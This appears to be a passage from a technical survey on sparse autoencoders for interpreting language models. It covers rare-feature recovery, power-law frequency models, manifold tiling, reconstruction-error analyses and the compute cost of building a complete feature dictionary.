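In the two smaller settings, a longer tail made recovery worse, as expected. Recovery dropped much more for a ReLU SAE, the type Templeton and colleagues used for Claude. Its score with 3,072 directions fell from 0.98 at exponent 0 to 0.33 at exponent 1.

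In the two larger settings, the TopK SAE scored higher when the directions' frequencies had a long tail than when they were equal. With 12,288 equally common directions, it scored 0.18, barely above the roughly 0.14 expected from random directions, so it had learned almost nothing. Unequal frequencies may help because the most common directions stand out and the SAE can at least learn those. An average score of 0.36 could come from a dictionary that found about a fifth of the directions and missed the rest, or from one that found all of them badly.

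The tail in this experiment is also shorter than the tail in language. Even at exponent 1, the rarest of the 12,288 directions appeared in about one input in 2,000, or nearly 500 times in the million training inputs. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) does not accept a different experiment as evidence about the long tail in language, because each of the 128 features in that experiment appeared in about 9% of inputs.

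The experiment shows that an SAE can fail on directions for which it has plenty of examples. Choi and colleagues' per-input search recovered nearly all the directions from the same data at every exponent. The threshold for Claude might therefore depend partly on the SAE, and a better method might find rarer concepts in the same text. Choi and colleagues have not shown that the advantage holds in models with billions of parameters or in much larger dictionaries.

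*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses a benchmark that includes a separate score for detecting the rarest 25% of features. The benchmark has 16,384 true features and gives the SAE one latent for each, so a lack of latents can't explain a failure. The paper reports that correcting for the unequal nudges improves the learning of rare features, which again suggests that training is part of the problem.

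### Which entries come first

Peng and colleagues address the order in which a growing dictionary acquires its entries. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of true direction $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all directions rarer than the $m$th most common. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents recovers direction $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

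for some constant $C$. A direction is safe, in other words, if it is common enough to outweigh everything the dictionary has no room for.

The guarantee depends heavily on how steeply the frequencies fall. With an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, it covers at least the most common $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ directions, up to a constant factor. For a million latents, that is about a thousand directions when $\alpha = 2$ and about ten when $\alpha = 1.2$.

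At $\alpha = 1$, the guarantee almost disappears. With $M$ true directions in total, $T(m)$ is about $\ln(M/m)$ times the frequency of the most common direction. Even if $C$ were only 1, the dictionary would need latents for more than a third of the directions before the theorem covered any of them. The Claude thresholds suggest an exponent close to 1, so the theorem guarantees very little for dictionaries like those.

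Peng and colleagues report that trained SAEs recovered a much larger share of directions than the theorem guarantees. They simulated 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time and exponents from 0.8 to 2.4. They ranked the directions from most to least common and measured how far down the ranking an SAE could go while still recovering at least 90% of the directions up to that point. At an exponent of 1.6, with the right number of active latents, about 94% to 96% of the latents in a narrow dictionary had counterparts with similar activations in every wider one.

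Their real dictionaries behaved similarly. The wider ones had about as many broad latents as the narrow ones, plus a longer tail of specific latents. This evidence, which comes from models unrelated to Claude, supports the idea that SAEs learn common concepts first, but it doesn't test the particular threshold of one over the number of alive latents.

### The rule applied to other dictionaries

A dictionary's width alone is a poor guide to how rare a concept it can represent, because some of its latents may be dead. About 15 million latents were alive in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, more than in the Claude dictionary that was twice as wide. If the Claude rule also held for GPT-4, OpenAI's dictionary would have latents for slightly rarer concepts.

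Many of the dictionaries in 2026 studies are far smaller. The widest that Peng and colleagues trained have 131,072 latents, and the widest that Choi and colleagues trained on real models have 12,288. The C²R tests on Gemma-2-2B used a width of 65,536 latents. By the Claude rule, a concept would have to occur about once in 65,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary of that width, even if all the latents were alive. That frequency is about 180 times the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary. Most measurements of splitting and absorption come from dictionaries of roughly this size or smaller, so they mainly concern concepts far more common than those in the long tail.

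## How long the tail is and what reconstruction error contains

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that the concepts too rare to get a latent could be nearly everything a model represents. By their count, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary contained 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Yet Claude also knew about the city's small coffee shops and could answer questions about where its streets cross. Olah and Jermyn presume that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each of these has its own feature, Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion.

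They compare these features to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but infer from its effects. They think the vast majority of features may be this rare, though each matters less because it seldom comes up. Passages the model has memorized could add many more rare features. Without a breakthrough in efficiency, they write, it may be "effectively impossible" to find features below some frequency.

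This was an informal note, and Anthropic asked readers to treat it like a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting. Its weakest step is inferring from Claude's knowledge of a coffee shop that Claude has a feature for that shop. As with the London boroughs, Claude might represent the shop only as a combination of other features.

Researchers also use "dark matter" for the reconstruction error, which they can measure. Shi and colleagues point out that the literature reports several different quantities under this name. Missing features add to the reconstruction error, but other things can too. A dictionary could also miss a huge number of rare features and still have very little error, depending on how quickly feature frequencies fall.

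### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among the model's features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents. The total loss is then

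$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each latent is used for only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that feature absorption violates the first assumption and superposition violates the second, but these assumptions make the problem solvable.

The simplest case is a discrete feature, which is either absent or present with strength 1. If the feature has no latent, the SAE misses it and the loss is 1. With one latent, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains, so a second latent would not lower the loss further. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore lowers the total loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features. This roughly matches the order in which the Claude dictionaries acquired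 latents for elements and cities.

Now suppose that frequencies follow a power law,

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much faster frequencies fall than under Zipf's law, so Zipf's law corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. (In the derivation of the Claude threshold, $\alpha$ stood for the whole exponent.) The loss that more latents could remove is $(1-\lambda)$ times the combined frequency of all the features that have no latent. For $\alpha > 0$ and an unlimited supply of features, this loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Researchers observe power laws of this kind when they widen real dictionaries. Ten times as many latents cut the removable loss by about 68% when $\alpha = 0.5$, but by only about 21% when $\alpha = 0.1$.

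### How much the exponent matters

Suppose a model represents a billion concepts, and a dictionary has one latent for each of the 12 million most common. The dictionary then covers 1.2% of the concepts whatever the exponent $\alpha$ is, but the share of concept *occurrences* it covers depends strongly on $\alpha$.

| Frequency of the $i$th concept | $\alpha$ | Share of occurrences without a latent |
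|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/i^{0.8}$ | −0.2 | 60% |
| Falls as $1/i$ (Zipf's law) | 0 | 21% |
| Falls as $1/i^{1.2}$ | 0.2 | 2% |
| Falls as $1/i^{1.5}$ | 0.5 | 0.02% |

Under Zipf's law, the uncovered share is approximately $\ln(M/N)$ divided by $\ln M + 0.58$, where $M$ is the number of concepts. Here that is 4.42 divided by 21.3, or about 21%. The result also depends on the guess of a billion concepts, and with ten billion it rises to 28%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the uncovered share stays at about 0.02% however many concepts there are, because the additional ones hardly ever occur.

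So 988 million missing concepts could account for a fifth of all concept occurrences in the text the model reads, or for one in 5,000. The second case would be good enough for someone who wants to explain typical behaviour, but not for an auditor looking for one rare and dangerous concept, because the dictionary still has no latent for almost 99% of the concepts.

The exponent is very uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire and measured how quickly the frequencies fall. On logarithmic axes, the slope between the 100th and the 10,000th latent was −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other. They interpret these slopes as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By their definition, however, the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which gives $\alpha$ values of −0.26 and −0.43 and implies a heavier tail than Zipf's.

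Both readings treat latents as matching features one to one, but splitting and absorption change how often latents fire. Michaud and colleagues also take a second approach, which they call highly speculative. They suppose that a language model itself learns features in order of frequency. If so, $\alpha$ could be estimated from how quickly language models improve with size, and published rates suggest values of 0.07 and 0.34. Together, these estimates are compatible with almost anything in the table.

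### When one feature takes most of the latents

The model becomes more worrying when some features are continuous. A *feature manifold* is a feature whose possible values form a continuous shape in several dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. The standard candidates are the rings that seem to represent days of the week and months of the year.

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis, are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. Extra latents still lower the loss because, as in absorption, one latent that points straight at a point has a smaller penalty than two that add up to it. If every point were reconstructed exactly from its two nearest latents, the average penalty would be 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. As latents were added,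 the trained SAEs covered the circle with narrower arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly for dozens of latents. This is called tiling, and it resembles the splitting of discrete concepts, except that the splitting of a continuous shape has no natural end.

To see what tiling does to rare features, suppose the loss on every feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ with the number of its latents. At the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes:

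$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges. The most common features therefore keep a fixed share of the latents, however wide the dictionary becomes. The dictionary discovers feature $i$ only once $n_i$ reaches about 1, so the number of discovered features grows as

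$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. The total loss now falls as $N^{-\beta}$, mainly because the dictionary tiles common features more finely.

A single manifold is enough to cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold, kept all the others discrete, and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. With 100 million latents and a $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, the best allocation found only 3 million features. It is easy to check roughly why. One more latent on the manifold is worth $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for the next undiscovered feature is worth $i^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, these are equal when the manifold has about 97 million latents and the other features have about 3 million. (The simulation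 solved for the best allocation. Nobody trained an SAE of that size.)

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to $N$, which Michaud and colleagues treat as the benign case. This case can still waste many latents, because their equations imply that the number of discovered features is about $(\beta-\alpha)/(1+\beta)$ times the number of latents. Under Zipf's law with $\beta = 0.05$, this is roughly one feature for every 20 latents.

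We can't determine from the Claude threshold alone which case applies. In this model, the frequency of the rarest discovered feature falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the benign case and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the other. The threshold for Claude fell roughly as $N^{-1}$, so either exponent could be close to zero. We would also need to know how many features are more common than each threshold.

### Why tiling may not happen in practice

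Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real dictionaries waste their latents this way, and their own experiments give good reason to doubt it. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, SAEs did waste latents, and the loss fell with a $\beta$ of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents without levelling off. But all the points on such a surface have the same length, whereas a feature in a real model can presumably vary in strength. When the researchers varied the length between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

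The flat boundary at which a ReLU latent starts firing probably explains the difference. A latent that should fire only within 15 degrees of its own direction needs a threshold of 0.97 for points of length 1. But a point of length 2 reaches that threshold up to about 61 degrees away. So a latent can't fire only within a narrow arc if the strength of the feature varies.

Olah's discussion of multidimensional features, in the same *Circuits Updates*, supports the assumption that features vary in strength. He proposes that in a linear representation, scaling a vector changes the intensity of a feature but not its meaning. Each point on a manifold then becomes a ray from the origin, and meaning changes only with the angle. If real features work like this, the experiments with varying lengths are the relevant ones. Olah says he isn't confident that the definition will last.

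Tiling should also be visible in the decoder, because many latents on one small manifold would have to point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but very few were extremely close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined further, that neighbour never fired on a sample of more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs weren't tiling a manifold together. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, which the researchers could not explain.

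In a dictionary for the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours. These may be duplicates, because an L1 penalty barely discourages two latents from sharing a direction.

This makes extreme tiling in Gemma-2-2B unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a milder form. A high-dimensional manifold has room for many latents that are not close to parallel. Michaud and colleagues add that a simple manifold might ripple through many extra dimensions, and they don't know how an SAE would handle that. They leave the question open because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of real manifolds.

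### Predicting the error

Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries fell with width as a power law plus a constant, which suggests that some error would remain at any width. They speculated that part of each activation might have little structure, like random noise. Judging from their experiment with 768-dimensional noise, widening a dictionary tenfold would reduce its error on noise by only about 9%, compared with about 45% on activations of similar size from GPT-2 Small.

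Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error is predictable. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded about 247,000 activations. For each dictionary, they fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. One predicts the size of the error from the activation $x$. The other predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$:

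$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

The first regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, and usually over 90%. The second explained about half of the variance of the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The second regression's predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with $x$. They would have pointed in almost the same direction as $x$ if the regression had only been correcting for the length of these SAEs' reconstructions, which are about 10% too short.

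Missing features would explain both results. Suppose the error consists of perpendicular missing features, each either inactive or active at a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features, and a linear readout can compute this sum exactly by weighting each feature's direction by $s_i$. If the missing features also lie in directions that the learned features mostly avoid, a matrix can extract the whole error vector.

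Engels and colleagues call the part that $B$ predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Linear error shrank as dictionaries grew wider. At the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across several widths when L0 was fixed, and this also held for individual tokens. They think wider dictionaries keep learning missing features from the linear error, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE itself, which recovers the directions and strengths of its features imperfectly.

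To test this reading, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Latents from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automatic interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction, but we would expect larger ones if one part consisted of missing features and the other contained none.

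A linear map can also fail to find missing features. If missing features make up 20% of the variance of the activations and are spread evenly over the same dimensions as everything else, the best linear prediction of the error is one fifth of $x$, which explains only 20% of the error's variance. The other 80% would count as nonlinear error, even though it consisted entirely of ordinary features the dictionary had not learned.

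But this can't be the main explanation at the middle layers. If a wider dictionary cut the missing share from 20% to 10%, the nonlinear error in this example would fall from 16% of the total variance to 9%. Engels and colleagues saw no such fall at those layers. They saw some decline at other layers, where they had fewer dictionaries to compare.

They also checked their method on data whose composition they controlled. To make it, they treated the output of one SAE as the true activation, removed some latents to imitate missing features, and added two kinds of noise. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. A similar test with random directions in place of learned ones did not work as expected, so the method relies on some structure in learned dictionaries that nobody has fully described.

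*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides more evidence that the linear part of the error contains missing features. It trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text alone. These SAEs left less error on that text than the general Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. This is expected if the narrower training text allowed the SAEs to learn features that the general ones had missed.

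### Error from curvature

Engels and colleagues do not explain why the error differs so much between layers. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation, starting from the idea that a model's activations lie near a curved surface. A small part of a curve is nearly straight, but the gap between the curve and its tangent line grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. A few latents can only combine into a flat piece, so a dictionary needs many such pieces to follow a surface that bends sharply.

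One study measured the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it also estimated the curvature and the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which activations can vary locally. It then compared these estimates with the *width exponent*, which describes how fast the error falls as a dictionary gets wider.

Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the width exponent between layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Many things change gradually with depth in a network, so the close fit could be a coincidence. To test for this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents. Predictions based on geometry were more accurate than those from any formula based on depth alone. A regression fitted on one model also predicted the other model's exponents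 almost as well as a regression fitted directly on that other model.

In real layers, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise together, so the researchers used 150 artificial surfaces to separate their effects. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as dictionary width increased, explaining 82% of the variation on surfaces with at least seven dimensions. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained with the widest dictionary, compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

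The evidence for a permanent floor in real models is much weaker. Only six layers had dictionaries of enough different widths to estimate one. The estimated floors were higher at layers with more curvature and a higher intrinsic dimension, but with three layers in each model, this ordering would arise by chance about one time in 36. The widest dictionaries were also undertrained, which could make a curve flatten early. The authors estimate that dictionaries with a million latents received about a quarter of the training text they needed.

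In theory, the infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe would reconstruct even a sharply curved surface perfectly. As Shi and colleagues note, curvature can therefore require more latents without implying any error that remains at unlimited width. The abstract of *The Geometric Wall* in the 2026 ICML listings overstates the problem by saying that any sparse linear approximation of a curved surface must leave an irreducible error. The full paper concludes more carefully that extra width reduces the error only slowly, over the widths that researchers can train.

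Curvature and rare features may also be hard to tell apart with these measurements. The curvature estimate measures how much more variance a flat fit leaves unexplained in a large neighbourhood of activations than in a small one. In a real model, the larger neighbourhood probably also contains more distinct features, which would raise the estimate even without curvature. The experiment with artificial surfaces doesn't rule this out, because those surfaces had no discrete features.

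### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the dictionary or its training text.

| Source of the problem | What a researcher should see |
|---|---|
| Rare features without latents | More text about a topic lowers the error on that topic, and wider dictionaries fix some tokens while leaving others unchanged |
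| Tiling of common manifolds | Groups of live latents cover neighbouring values of one quantity, and merging them barely raises the error |
| Curvature | On the same text, the error depends on the geometry of the layer, and allowing more active latents lowers it |
| Unstructured noise | Neither more text nor more width helps much, and an SAE trained on the error finds little |
| Errors by the encoder | A better search for active latents, with the same decoder, lowers the error |

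Engels and colleagues kept the decoder of several dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a search for the best feature activations on each input. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed. A poor encoder therefore causes some of the error in these dictionaries, though apparently not the part that persists as the dictionaries get wider.

Results on clinical text support the idea that missing rare features cause reconstruction error, but the pattern of error across tokens fits it less well. If most of the error came from discrete missing features, a wider dictionary should remove it from exactly those tokens whose features had just gained a latent. Engels and colleagues found instead that larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, and that a single scaling factor predicts the size of that error well.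 This suggests that most of the remaining error at those widths has some other source.

But we can infer little from this about how many rare features there are. If frequencies fall with an $\alpha$ of 0.5, a billion concepts could together make up only 0.02% of occurrences. The Claude dictionaries may leave 35% of variance unexplained, so no measurement of average error would reveal whether those concepts are missing. A researcher has to look at the tokens where a particular rare concept occurs.

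To test whether the dictionary is missing features, a researcher could start with the London boroughs that have no latent and train linear probes to recognize each one from the activation, the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. If the probe works on the error but not on the reconstruction, the dictionary has missed something that the model represents. If it works on the reconstruction, other latents together already carry the information. If it fails even on the full activation, the model may have no direction for that borough at that layer, in which case a wider dictionary could not recover one. None of these studies reports such a test, so the estimate of a billion missing features remains an extrapolation from Claude's knowledge.

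## The argument that a complete list of concepts is infeasible

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they did not believe they had found anywhere near all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total but thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. They also believed that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need "billions or trillions of features".

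Neither group set this out as a formal argument, but their remarks, together with Olah and Jermyn's note on rare features, amount to one with five premises:

1. A frontier model represents concepts far rarer than any existing dictionary can resolve.
2. Each of these concepts needs a latent of its own.
3. A dictionary with more latents needs proportionally more training text, so its compute grows with the square of its width.
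4. Researchers have to repeat the work at every layer.
5. Someone, or some model, has to label and check every latent.

If all five claims are true, a complete list would take more resources than anyone is likely to commit. The weakest is probably the claim that every concept needs its own latent.

### Rare concepts and combinations of common ones

Claude clearly has knowledge of very rare things. Olah mentions in Anthropic's updates that this knowledge includes who he is, although the team was a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" latent. But, as with the coffee shops, Claude may not have a separate direction for each rare thing.

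Street crossings, one of Olah and Jermyn's examples, show how this could work. A city with 2,000 streets has about two million pairs. A model that can determine whether two streets cross presumably doesn't have a direction for each pair. It could represent the two streets separately and compute the answer in later layers.

A thousand latents form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, so combinations of 12 million alive latents could in principle express far more than a billion concepts. This weakens the infeasibility argument, because a billion concepts would not require a billion latents. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to New York City, and the experiment that broke the Einstein latent into parts suggests that at least some narrow latents are combinations of broader ones.

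A complete list of latents would only partly help an auditor if a dangerous concept were a combination of three ordinary latents. A dictionary of a million latents has about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ possible triples, too many for anyone to read through, so the auditor would still have to think of the right combination.

Without something like the probe test on the missing London boroughs, the "billion" in the cost estimates remains a guess.

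### What a billion latents would cost

Templeton and colleagues report that the compute for training an SAE is proportional to its width multiplied by the number of training steps, if everything else stays the same. They trained on each piece of text only once, so more steps means more text. If the amount of text $T$ must also grow in proportion to the number of latents $N$, as they expect, the compute grows with the square of $N$:

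$$\text{compute} \propto N \times T, \qquad T \propto N, \qquad \text{so compute} \propto N^2$$

The largest Claude dictionary had 12 million alive latents. A dictionary with a billion would have 83 times as many and take roughly 7,000 times the compute ($83^2 \approx 6,900$), assuming compute grows with the square of the number of latents.

Whether that is a lot depends on how much compute the first dictionary took, which Anthropic did not publish. For a rough estimate, suppose a hypothetical model has 120 billion parameters and 100 layers, each activation is a list of 10,000 numbers, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A dictionary with a billion latents stores two directions of 10,000 numbers for each latent, which makes 20 trillion parameters, or about 167 times as many as the model has. Training compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so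 training the dictionary takes about 167 times as much compute per token as training the model did.

Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent. At that ratio, a billion latents would need 2.5 trillion tokens, a sixth of the model's training data. Training the dictionary for a *single layer* would then take about 28 times the compute of the model's whole training run. Running the model to produce the activations would add only about 6% of a training run. So the 2024 judgement looks right for dictionaries of this size.

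The factor of 7,000 is less solid than it looks, because both the width and the text could grow at other rates.

| Assumption | Width | Text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text grows in proportion to alive latents | 83× | 83× | 6,900× |
| Text grows as $N^{0.65}$ | 83× | 18× | 1,500× |
| Dead latents accumulate as they did for Claude | about 500× | 83× | about 40,000× |

The middle row uses a measurement by Gao and colleagues, who found that on GPT-4 the text an SAE needed before its error stopped improving grew only as $N^{0.65}$. They add that this trend must eventually break, since the text available to each latent would shrink towards zero. At a billion latents, each would get about a fifth as much text as before. The measurement is also of average error, which rare concepts barely affect, so the smaller factor probably isn't safe to use for a dictionary meant to find them.

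The last row extrapolates from two Claude dictionaries, where eight times the width gave only 4.4 times as many live latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a similar problem in a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B, where tripling the width at the same L0 raised the share of dead latents from 77.4% to 89.4%. The number of live latents therefore grew only about 1.4 times. But a better training method can prevent most of these dead latents, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, so the last row deserves little weight.

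Extra compute also reduces the reconstruction error slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of variance their GPT-4 dictionaries left unexplained:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. Training an SAE with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining ($C = 1$) would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained. That is a long extrapolation, since the SAEs used to fit the curve were trained with a tiny fraction of that compute.

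The model also relies on information that the existing dictionary leaves out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest dictionary, GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Cheaper ways to train a dictionary

The square rule describes how researchers train SAEs now. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues suggest avoiding it with a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to one part of a large network. If the router divided a billion latents into 1,000 groups of a million and used one group per token, each token would involve a thousandth of the dictionary. The compute for one layer of the invented model would then fall from 28 training runs to about 3% of one. Running the model to get the activations would take more compute than training the SAE.

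This is the most serious objection to the cost estimate. Both research teams proposed it as future work. The risk is that a concept that appears in text from many groups may get a separate latent in each, which would use up latents without covering anything new.

Sparse kernels, routines that skip latents with a value of zero, save less compute. Ordinary training of a TopK SAE takes about five large matrix multiplications per step. Only the encoder's first pass has to involve every latent. The other multiplications need only the few latents that fire, so skipping the rest reduces compute by a factor of about five at most, from 28 training runs to about six.

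*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shrinks the decoder instead. Each latent's decoder direction can have nonzero values only in a small, fixed set of positions, so training has far fewer numbers to learn. In tests at a single site in a language model, a small set of positions preserved most of the model's predictive performance, and larger sets came close to the reconstruction quality of an ordinary decoder. This would help a billion-latent dictionary fit in memory, but it doesn't reduce the amount of text needed to learn a rare concept.

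Templeton and colleagues also hoped to reduce the amount of text needed by using gradients, which measure how much each direction affects the model's output, to learn rare features from fewer examples. But a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text appears only 2,500 times in 2.5 trillion tokens, and even a method that could learn it from 25 examples would need 25 billion tokens.

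Olah and Jermyn write that a method orders of magnitude more efficient doesn't seem totally impossible but is very uncertain.

### Repeating the work across layers

All the Claude dictionaries came from one layer. Covering every layer takes a lot of compute and storage, even with much narrower dictionaries. For the first Gemma Scope suite, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. For the second suite, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters.

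Developers of open suites have mostly chosen to cover more layers instead of training wider dictionaries:

| Suite | Largest model | Layers covered | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B | All, plus wider dictionaries on four | 16,000 and 256,000, up to 1 million on the four |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | All | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-8B | First nine of 36 | 16,000 and 65,000 on the suite's smallest model |

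The details come from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). He, Wang and colleagues covered every layer of two smaller Qwen models but only a quarter of the layers of the 8-billion-parameter one. They describe training a full suite for large models as still "highly resource-intensive". The widest dictionary in the table has about a thirtieth as many latents as the largest Claude dictionary from 2024.

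For the invented model, multiplying the compute for one layer by 100 gives about 2,800 training runs. This estimate is too high because neighbouring layers represent many of the same things. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a dictionary for several layers by joining single-layer ones, many of the latents they picked from different layers stood for roughly the same concept. They changed the procedure to skip latents in later layers that closely resembled ones already chosen.

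A shared dictionary could also find features that no single-layer dictionary can represent properly. Templeton and colleagues believe that large models spread many features across layers. An activation contains everything that earlier layers have added, but if a later layer completes a feature, a dictionary for an earlier layer captures only part of it.

Crosscoders deal with this by letting one latent help reconstruct several layers at once. In the simplest version, compute grows with the square of the number of layers, because the decoder connects every pair. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels to make this growth roughly linear. Their crosscoders still cover only four layers of each model. A related kind of dictionary spans all layers, but only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

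### Whether larger models make it worse

The estimates so far are for a fixed model, but frontier models have grown since 2024. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of model size using a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The models' pretraining compute ranged from roughly a millionth of GPT-4's to the same amount as GPT-4. Each SAE used 32 active latents per token.

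Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Widening the dictionary also reduced the error more slowly in larger models, which matters more as the dictionary grows. If the error with $N$ latents fell as $N^{-0.1}$ for a small model and $N^{-0.05}$ for a large one (invented exponents), halving it would take about a thousand times as many latents for the small model and about a million times as many for the large one.

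Part of this effect may come from fixing the number of active latents at 32. A larger model probably has more features active on each token, so the same cap would leave more of them out. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead raised the number of active latents with the size of the activations, in Llama and Qwen models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and found no decline in how well the dictionaries used their latents. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, more than 97% of the 32,768 latents had distinct directions.

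This is weaker counter-evidence than it sounds. If nearly every latent represents something different, the model has enough features to fill a small dictionary, but we still don't know how many features the dictionary left out. If larger models have more features, their dictionaries should be easier to fill.

Another recent result agrees with Gao and colleagues, though it concerns weights instead of activations. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained dictionaries on the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. With the same dictionary size and number of active latents, the dictionary explained the largest share of variance for the smallest Qwen3.5 model compared, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

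The evidence leans towards it being harder to list every concept in a larger model, but the only test that isolates the effect of size within one model family is from 2024 and measures reconstruction error instead of the share of concepts found. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026.

### Labelling and checking

If people did the labelling, it would be the worst part of the job. Just reading a billion finished labels, at one per second for eight hours a day, would take one person about 95 years.

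The objection that automated labelling takes comparatively little compute is correct as far as writing the labels goes. If a language model reads 3,000 tokens of examples and instructions for each latent, it reads 3 trillion tokens for a billion latents. Reading a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one, so if the labeller is as large as the hypothetical model, labelling one layer takes about 7% of the compute of a training run. Training the dictionary takes the compute of 28 runs.

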